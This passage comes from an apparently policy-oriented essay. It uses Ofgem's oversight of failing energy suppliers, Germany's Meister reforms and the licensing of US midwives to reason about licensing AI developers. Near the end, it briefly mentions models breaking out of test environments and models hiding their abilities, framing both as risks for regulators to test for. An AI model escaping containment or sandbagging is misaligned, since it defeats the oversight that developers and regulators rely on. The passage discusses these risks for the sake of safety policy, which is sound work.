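Owners could gain from a failure. A supplier that had bought energy in advance at 2020 prices owned contracts that were very valuable by late 2021. If it went bankrupt, administrators sold those contracts to repay its creditors, and anything left over went to the shareholders. The company that took on its customers bought energy for them at the higher price and charged the difference to the levy. Ofgem and the government later took steps to stop this.

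### How Ofgem supervised the suppliers

Ofgem had expected some suppliers to fail, and until 2021 failures had cost customers little. Oxera mainly criticised Ofgem for never seriously comparing the benefits of more competition with the growing cost of a large failure, not for allowing failures as such. Ofgem didn't collect financial data from the whole industry until March 2020, although many suppliers' published accounts already contained warning signs. It had also relied on auditors and industry codes that weren't designed to do a regulator's job.

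Ofgem saw the problem with credit balances and in October 2019 proposed that suppliers protect at least half of them, for example with a parent company guarantee. It delayed the plan after suppliers and others raised complications. By March 2021 it had concluded that protection would cost more than sharing out the losses after each failure and would be hardest on small suppliers. That conclusion may have seemed reasonable after years of small failures, but the price shock came before Ofgem had put any alternative in place.

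Oxera thought Ofgem could have required owners to invest substantial capital before entering the market and to add more as their companies grew. Oxera acknowledged that this would have kept some suppliers out and probably raised prices.

### Octopus and the suppliers that failed

Octopus Energy also entered the household market in the 2010s. During the crisis it took on 580,000 customers from failed suppliers, and it later took over Bulb's customers. It has become one of the country's largest suppliers, and it entered under the same lax rules as Avro.

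Octopus didn't look obviously safer on paper. Like every failed supplier in Oxera's sample, it had negative equity, meaning that it owed more than it owned. So did OVO, another large newcomer that survived. Profit margins were also similar among the companies that failed and those that didn't. The failed suppliers differed a lot from one another:

| Failed supplier | Customers' credit as a share of total assets | Energy bought ahead |
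| --- | --- | --- |
| Avro | About 80% in 2020 | 20% for three months ahead, 15% for nine |
| People's Energy | Up to 40% in 2020 | 46% to 67% for six months ahead |
| PFP Energy | Up to about 40% in 2020 | 91% for three months ahead, about 70% for nine |
| CNG Energy | Under 10% | All its fixed contracts, for at least nine months |

The free-bet explanation fits Avro well, but PFP Energy had bought most of its energy ahead and still failed. CNG, which supplied businesses, failed mainly because it lost customers that made up about 80% of its business. Oxera concluded that no single measure predicted failure, although most of the failed companies had several weaknesses.

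The biggest difference was probably that Octopus had investors able and willing to cover its losses. It began as part of an investment group and later attracted large energy companies and funds as shareholders. Most of the surviving suppliers had also bought a large share of their energy well in advance. But a rich shareholder didn't guarantee survival. The oil company BP owned part of Pure Planet, which failed in October 2021 after BP decided to stop supporting it.

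A regulator would have struggled to tell these companies apart with an entry test. A new supplier has no record, and its hedging plans can change the week after it gets a licence. A rule against negative equity, applied to companies already trading, would have caught Octopus and OVO as well as Avro. A regulator could have asked who would cover a company's losses and required a binding guarantee. Octopus might well have been able to provide one, and BP would have had to decide at the start how much it was willing to lose.

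Such a requirement would make a supplier's owners bear more of the losses if they were wrong, and the regulator wouldn't need to identify the best-run companies. It could also rise with the number of customers. At a hypothetical £100 per customer, a supplier with 10,000 customers would need £1m of capital, while one of Bulb's size, with 1.6 million, would need £160m. A small newcomer could still enter, but it couldn't grow that large on its customers' money. The disadvantage is that a well-run supplier without rich backers would have to grow more slowly.

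The comparison with AI is imperfect because a neolab mostly spends its investors' money, not its customers', though it could still be judgment-proof.

### Bad luck and bad selection

The price shock was exceptionally large, and it would be unfair to treat every company it bankrupted as reckless. The National Audit Office's counts of household suppliers allow a rough comparison with earlier years:

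| Year | Suppliers at the start | Exits during the year | Share leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 68 | 10 | 15% |
| 2019 | 62 | 12 | 19% |
| 2020 | 58 | 8 | 14% |
| 2021 | 52 | 29 | 56% |

About 8 suppliers would have left in 2021 at the average rate of the three earlier years. The other 21 exits that year are a crude estimate of the shock's effect. These figures include mergers and leave out Bulb. Thirty suppliers left in the three earlier years, when prices were much calmer, which suggests that the field was already fragile.

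But bad luck doesn't fully explain those 21 exits, since every supplier faced the same wholesale prices and none of the large old companies failed. Some of those large companies had advantages that had nothing to do with being careful, such as sister companies that owned power stations and earned more when prices rose. Comparing suppliers of the same size and age, with similar customers, would show more clearly how much hedging and capital helped.

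The price cap hurt even careful suppliers. Oxera calculated that from late 2020 a supplier that bought its energy six months ahead paid more for it than the cap allowed it to charge. The National Audit Office thought many suppliers would probably have failed even without the cap, because they had little money in reserve.

Competition may also have weakened the incumbents. The six large companies' average profit margin rose to about 4% in 2016 but was negative by 2019. That left them with less money to absorb a shock, which isn't a selection effect. But the price cap also began in 2019, so the newcomers can't be blamed for all of that year's losses.

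### Tighter rules after 2019

From mid-2019 Ofgem checked whether an applicant had enough resources, understood its obligations and was fit to hold a licence. Afterwards no more than one new supplier entered in any quarter, and Ofgem staff told Oxera that applications had dropped dramatically. These checks probably deterred people from applying, but low margins and the new price cap also made the business less attractive.

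Oxera also reported that no supplier licensed under the new test had failed, but this is little evidence that the test worked, because the National Audit Office found that no household supplier had yet entered the market with such a licence. All seven that entered between July 2019 and the Audit Office's report in June 2022 used licences that Ofgem had granted under the old rules. Oxera's list of failures includes four companies that, by its dating, entered between October 2019 and May 2020. A government that announces a stricter licence for AI developers could have the same problem if companies can get licences under the old rules first and use them later.

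The test also did not apply to the 60 or so suppliers already in the market. In January 2021 Ofgem began to require existing suppliers to manage their finances responsibly, with extra checks when they reached 50,000 and 200,000 customers. These extra checks address the weakness of a one-off approval like ValuJet's. An AI regulator could similarly repeat its assessment each time a developer's training compute grew tenfold.

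Ofgem has since introduced capital targets that grow with a supplier's customer numbers, which is much closer to what Oxera said Ofgem should have considered before the crisis. These targets can't explain why there were only 23 suppliers in May 2022, because most of the weak companies had already gone. Their effect on entry is also hard to separate from the effects of the price cap and investors' memories of 2021. Some of the people the National Audit Office consulted worried that stricter rules would keep out companies with new ideas, such as tariffs that reward households for using electricity when it's plentiful.

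## Tests of competence for German craftsmen and American midwives

A licence can also depend on skill. Applicants take a course or pass an exam, and the authorities assume that people who know how to do the work will do less harm. Compared with a capital requirement, a skill requirement is closer to asking an AI developer for evidence of safety. Germany dropped its skill requirements for dozens of trades in 2004 and restored them for some in 2020. In the early twentieth century, many American states introduced skill requirements for midwives, who could previously practise without training.

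### The German reform of 2004

Until 2004, anyone who wanted to run a business in one of 94 German crafts, from roofing to hairdressing, needed a master craftsman's certificate, the *Meister*. Candidates first had to complete an apprenticeship of two or three years. Full-time courses for the certificate took another one to three years and cost €4,000 to €10,000 in all, according to *Regulatory Effects of the Amendment to the HwO in 2004* (Rostam-Afschar, 2015), a study for the European Commission. The exam covers the craft, business and law, and how to teach apprentices.

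From January 2004, craftsmen in 53 of these trades could start a business without the certificate. Only six trades kept the old rule unchanged, including chimney sweeps, opticians and dental technicians, whose mistakes can endanger people. In the other 35, such as roofing and plumbing, a journeyman (a qualified craftsman without the Meister) could start a business after six years' work, four of them in a position of responsibility. In eight of these 35, people also often used an exemption for simple tasks that anyone can learn within three months.

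The six unchanged trades can serve as a comparison. If self-employment rose everywhere after 2004, perhaps because of the economy, it should have risen in them too, and only the extra rise in the 53 deregulated trades would be due to the reform. Rostam-Afschar gives the percentage of people in each group who were self-employed:

| Trades | 2002 | 2003 | 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully deregulated (53) | 7.9% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
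| Partly deregulated (27) | 15.2% | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Partly deregulated, with frequent use of the exemption (8) | 12.4% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| Unchanged (6) | 19.3% | 19.7% | 19.3% |

Between 2003 and 2008 the share rose by 2.2 percentage points in the 53 fully deregulated trades and fell by 0.4 in the unchanged ones. The estimated effect of the reform is therefore 2.6 points, or 1.9 if the comparison starts in 2002. Comparing the fully deregulated trades with the 27 partly deregulated ones gives an effect of 0.8 points from 2003 and roughly zero from 2002. But the reform also made entry easier in those 27 trades, so they are a poor comparison.

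The unchanged trades aren't ideal either. There are only six of them, their figures vary a lot from year to year, and a recession may affect denture making quite differently from tile laying. Few people can have changed trades in anticipation, though, because the government first announced the reform in March 2003 and it wasn't clear which trades it would cover.

### Who entered, and how long they lasted

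*Entry regulation and entrepreneurship* (Rostam-Afschar, 2014) made this kind of comparison with census data on individuals. People in the deregulated trades became much more likely to start a business, and the effect was strongest among those without vocational training. In the paper's 2010 version, the chance of entry almost doubled for less qualified craftsmen. The reform therefore lowered the average level of formal qualification among business owners.

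Most of the new businesses consisted of one person, often a former employee of another firm. Total employment hardly changed, and Rostam-Afschar found no clear effect on revenue or investment. A tiler who leaves his employer to work for himself may do the same work as before, so the drop in owners' qualifications probably overstates any drop in the skill of the people doing the work. Even under the old rule, a Meister would rarely have checked every pipe his employees repaired.

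It's less clear how long the new businesses survived. Rostam-Afschar found no change in the rate at which people left self-employment, but thought poor data might explain this. Other researchers have concluded that exits rose markedly. *A replication of ‘Entry regulation and entrepreneurship’* (2018) objects that his sample included people who weren't craftsmen, and reclassifies the trades to remove them.

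Exit rates could be higher even if the newcomers were good at their jobs, because new businesses close more often than old ones in most industries, and newcomers might also drive out established firms. Measuring survival would require grouping businesses by founding year and comparing groups from before and after the reform. Even the official register is imperfect for this, since by one estimate the number of active businesses is about 15% lower than the number registered.

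### Ratings of German craftsmen

Rostam-Afschar knew of no reliable data on the quality of German craftsmen's work before or after the reform. In *Masterful Meisters?*, Fredriksen, Runst and Bizer (2019) used customers' ratings on MyHammer, a website where people hire craftsmen, as a measure of quality. They looked at trades where they considered the certificate voluntary, and asked whether firms with a Meister were rated higher.

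Firms with a Meister got slightly better ratings. In the working-paper version, which covers 5,144 firms, Fredriksen and colleagues estimated that a firm with a Meister had a 93% chance of getting the top overall rating for a job, compared with 91% for other firms. For the quality of the work alone, the figures were 83% and 80%. Firms with a Meister also stayed on the website about 256 days longer, though a firm that leaves the website may still be in business.

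The difference could arise because the training makes people better at their work or because better craftsmen are more willing to take the exam. The certificate is useful to customers in both cases, but only in the first would making everyone take the course improve anyone's work. The true gap may also be larger than the ratings suggest, because 92% of customers gave the top overall rating, and bad firms may avoid a website that publishes ratings or leave it quickly. (The sample also includes painters, whose trade Rostam-Afschar lists as only partly deregulated.)

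These results suggest that a voluntary certificate, which Leland tended to prefer to a licence, still carries some information. They don't show whether quality fell after 2004, because the ratings come from years after the reform.

### The reversal of 2020

On 14 February 2020, Germany restored the master craftsman requirement in 12 of the 53 trades. The list in *Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht für 12 Gewerke* includes tilers, parquet layers, interior decorators, organ builders, coopers and makers of wooden toys. Few of these trades seem especially dangerous. The Bavarian government argued in *Das bedeutet die Wiedereinführung der Meisterpflicht* (2019) that the requirement would protect the quality of work and make apprenticeships more attractive.

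The research institute ifh Göttingen (2019) supported the reversal mainly for the sake of training, but noted that the solid evidence on the 2004 reform covered only effects that are easy to measure. Even on training, that evidence doesn't make an especially strong case for the reversal. Rostam-Afschar found that the reform had reduced training only slightly, and the number of new apprentices had been falling since 1997 in both regulated and deregulated trades.

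In Baden-Württemberg, 12,899 craft businesses registered in 2020, 2.1% fewer than the year before and the first fall in five years. Handwerk BW's *Betriebsstatistik zum 31.12.2020* attributes this mainly to the restored requirement. The figure covers all crafts in one state during the first year of the pandemic, so it's weak evidence by itself. But *Das Handwerk zwischen Corona-Krise und Rückvermeisterung* (Haverkamp, Runst and Proeger, 2021) found that the pandemic had not yet caused a general fall in start-ups or a rise in closures, which makes the requirement a more plausible explanation. Some founders may also have registered early to avoid the requirement, since it applied only to new businesses. British energy suppliers could similarly enter with licences granted under the old rules.

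A fall in registrations shows that the requirement keeps people out. To find out whether it keeps out the less competent, researchers would have to compare defects in work by firms that entered just before February 2020 with defects in work by firms that entered just after.

### American midwives

In 1900, American women usually gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, an average of 648 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. More than a third of these deaths were due to puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could spread with their hands and instruments.

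Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the laws that required midwives to have a licence. Twenty-two states had such a law in the period they studied, and they had figures from before and after the law for 18 of them. Because the laws came into force in different years, states that hadn't yet passed one could show what would probably have happened without it. Their basic equation was:

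ln(*M*) = β₀ + β₁*L* + controls + state effect + year effect + ε

*M* is maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in a given state and year, and *L* is 1 if midwives needed a licence there and 0 if they didn't. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as poverty, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes, such as new drugs. As in the bank study, ε is the unexplained variation. β₁ measures how the death rate changed in a state after it introduced licensing, compared with the other states in the same years.

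The estimate of β₁ was −0.076, which corresponds to a 7.3% fall in maternal deaths. Adding controls for the population, other health policies and the quality of water and milk hardly changed it, and the overall estimate is 7–8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If the whole effect came from those births, deaths among mothers attended by midwives fell by about 18%. This figure is rough, partly because it assumes that licensing didn't change how many women used a midwife.

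If the states that passed these laws were also improving hygiene in other ways, other deaths from infection should have fallen too, but Anderson and colleagues found no clear effect on deaths from tetanus or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth. Maternal deaths hadn't started falling faster before the laws. Attendants sometimes hid a death from puerperal fever by recording another cause, but deaths recorded under the most likely alternatives didn't rise. This evidence is much stronger than any available on the quality of German craftsmen's work.

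### Which requirements helped

Some states asked for very little. In Mississippi, officials judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California required a diploma from a recognised school of midwifery and an exam. The estimates for the three main types of law are:

| Requirement | States | Fall in maternal deaths |
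| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 8 | 5% |
| An exam | 5 | 5% |
| Graduation from a midwifery school, with few exceptions | 5 | 13% |

The differences between the types could be due to chance, but even basic instruction seems to have saved lives, probably because the most common mistakes were simple. Midwives learned to wash their hands, interfere as little as possible and recognise when they needed a doctor.

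The 7–8% combines the effects of selection and training. Some of the least competent attendants presumably stopped practising. Others kept practising but had learned to keep their hands clean. Census figures show no fall in the number of women who called themselves midwives, but the census probably missed many of the untrained neighbours and relatives who attended a birth or two a year. South Carolina required midwives to attend four deliveries under a nurse's supervision, which could teach a beginner and reveal who was unsuitable.

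Enforcement probably mattered too. The laws had a larger effect in cities than in the countryside, and by many accounts city authorities enforced them more strictly. New York City could inspect a midwife's home and equipment at any time. An entry exam could test whether a midwife knew that she should wash her hands, but not whether she would do it in practice.

Doctors had campaigned for the laws and blamed midwives for puerperal fever. But studies from the time found that mothers died more often when attended by a doctor than by a trained midwife. Doctors may have taken on harder cases, but they also carried infections from other patients and used forceps too readily. They had more education than midwives, but much of it did nothing to prevent these fatal infections.

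Licensing can also have the opposite effect on entry. Kiser used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study modern laws that let midwives who aren't nurses obtain a licence. Home births rose by 20–30%, with little sign of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. Because these licences gave women more choice of provider, we can learn little from them about what happens when a state first excludes untrained people.

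### Builders and plumbers hired online

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024), a study of home services in the United States, seems to contradict the midwifery result. It used records from a website where people hire builders, plumbers and similar workers. The records covered more than a million requests for work in 2015, according to *Research*, an article about the study in the trade magazine JLC.

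The website displayed a worker's licence after verifying it. Farronato and colleagues compared customers' choices before and after a licence appeared to estimate how much customers cared about it. Customers cared far more about reviews and prices. This doesn't prove that licences are useless, since customers may assume that everyone on the website is properly qualified.

A second comparison used differences in the rules between states and occupations. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* reports that stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with higher customer satisfaction.

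The results may differ partly because the midwifery laws introduced a requirement where there had been none, while the home-services study mostly compares stricter rules with looser ones. The first few lessons in hygiene may prevent far more harm than another year of training for someone who already has several years. Anderson and colleagues point out that earlier studies of small changes in health licensing mostly found little effect. For example, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work seemed to cost more in those states.

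The two studies also measure quite different things. Licensing might do nothing for satisfaction and still prevent serious accidents.

### Why ratings can miss rare harm

Suppose a careful electrician leaves a dangerous fault in 1 of every 10,000 jobs and a careless one in 10 of every 10,000. Their work looks equally neat, so customers give both 5 out of 5 unless a fault causes a fire, in which case they give 1. Even if every fault caused a fire before the customer wrote a review, the careless electrician's average rating would be 4.996 and the careful one's 4.9996. A licence that excluded all the careless electricians would prevent most of the fires but raise the average rating by less than 0.004.

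The small number of ratings makes this even harder. Firms with ratings on MyHammer had 11 each on average, and a careless electrician with 11 ratings would have about a 1% chance of having had a fire. The most-rated firm had 601 ratings, and a careless electrician with that many would still have a 55% chance of having had no fires.

Many faults come to light years after the customer has written a review, if at all. Lankau and Müller (2017), in *Advantages and disadvantages of occupational licensing vis-à-vis voluntary certification*, note that customers often have difficulty judging building work even after they've paid for it. Faults may also harm a neighbour or the next owner of the house, who can't leave a rating.

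Families had the same difficulty with midwives. At the average death rate, a midwife who attended 50 births a year would lose a mother about once every three years, and one who attended two a year would lose a mother about once every 77 years. No family could have noticed an 18% difference in death rates between two midwives. Researchers could detect the effect of licensing because officials had recorded deaths and their causes across whole states for decades.

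### When a test of competence sorts well

A test of competence can sort applicants only if it measures the relevant skill. Imagine that 30 of 100 AI companies can reliably stop a model from breaking out of a test environment and the other 70 can't. A good practical test passes 90% of the capable companies and 30% of the rest, so 27 capable companies and 21 others enter, and the capable share rises from 30% to 56%. If coaching lets 80% of the others pass, the share rises to only about 33%. A test of an unrelated skill, however difficult, would reduce the number of entrants but leave the capable share at 30%.

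The tested skill also has to help prevent the harm. Midwives' clean hands prevented a major cause of death, but a German tiler's knowledge of commercial law does little to stop tiles from falling off a wall. For AI, a record of brilliant research would be a bad test, since a company that can build a powerful model may not be able to contain it. A regulator might do better to check something more basic, such as whether a company knows how to disconnect a test from the internet, given the break-ins during Anthropic's badly configured tests.

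As with safety cases, it's much harder to examine whether a company would notice a model hiding its abilities. Skilled people can still be careless, so even a good exam needs inspections afterwards, as in New York. The Meister certificate is valid for life, and since 2004 an owner without one has been able to employ a manager who has it.

Finally, a government needs records of failures to judge whether a test works. Without death records, American states could have gone on testing midwives for decades without knowing whether it helped. An AI regulator would need reports of serious incidents from every developer, including those below the licensing threshold, so that it could compare licensed companies with unlicensed ones. Rostam-Afschar suggests changing craft rules in a few randomly chosen districts first and comparing them with similar districts that keep the old rules. There are too few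 frontier developers for that, but a government could introduce a test in stages and start recording incidents before the first stage. The effect of the midwifery laws could be measured in a similar way because they took effect at different dates.
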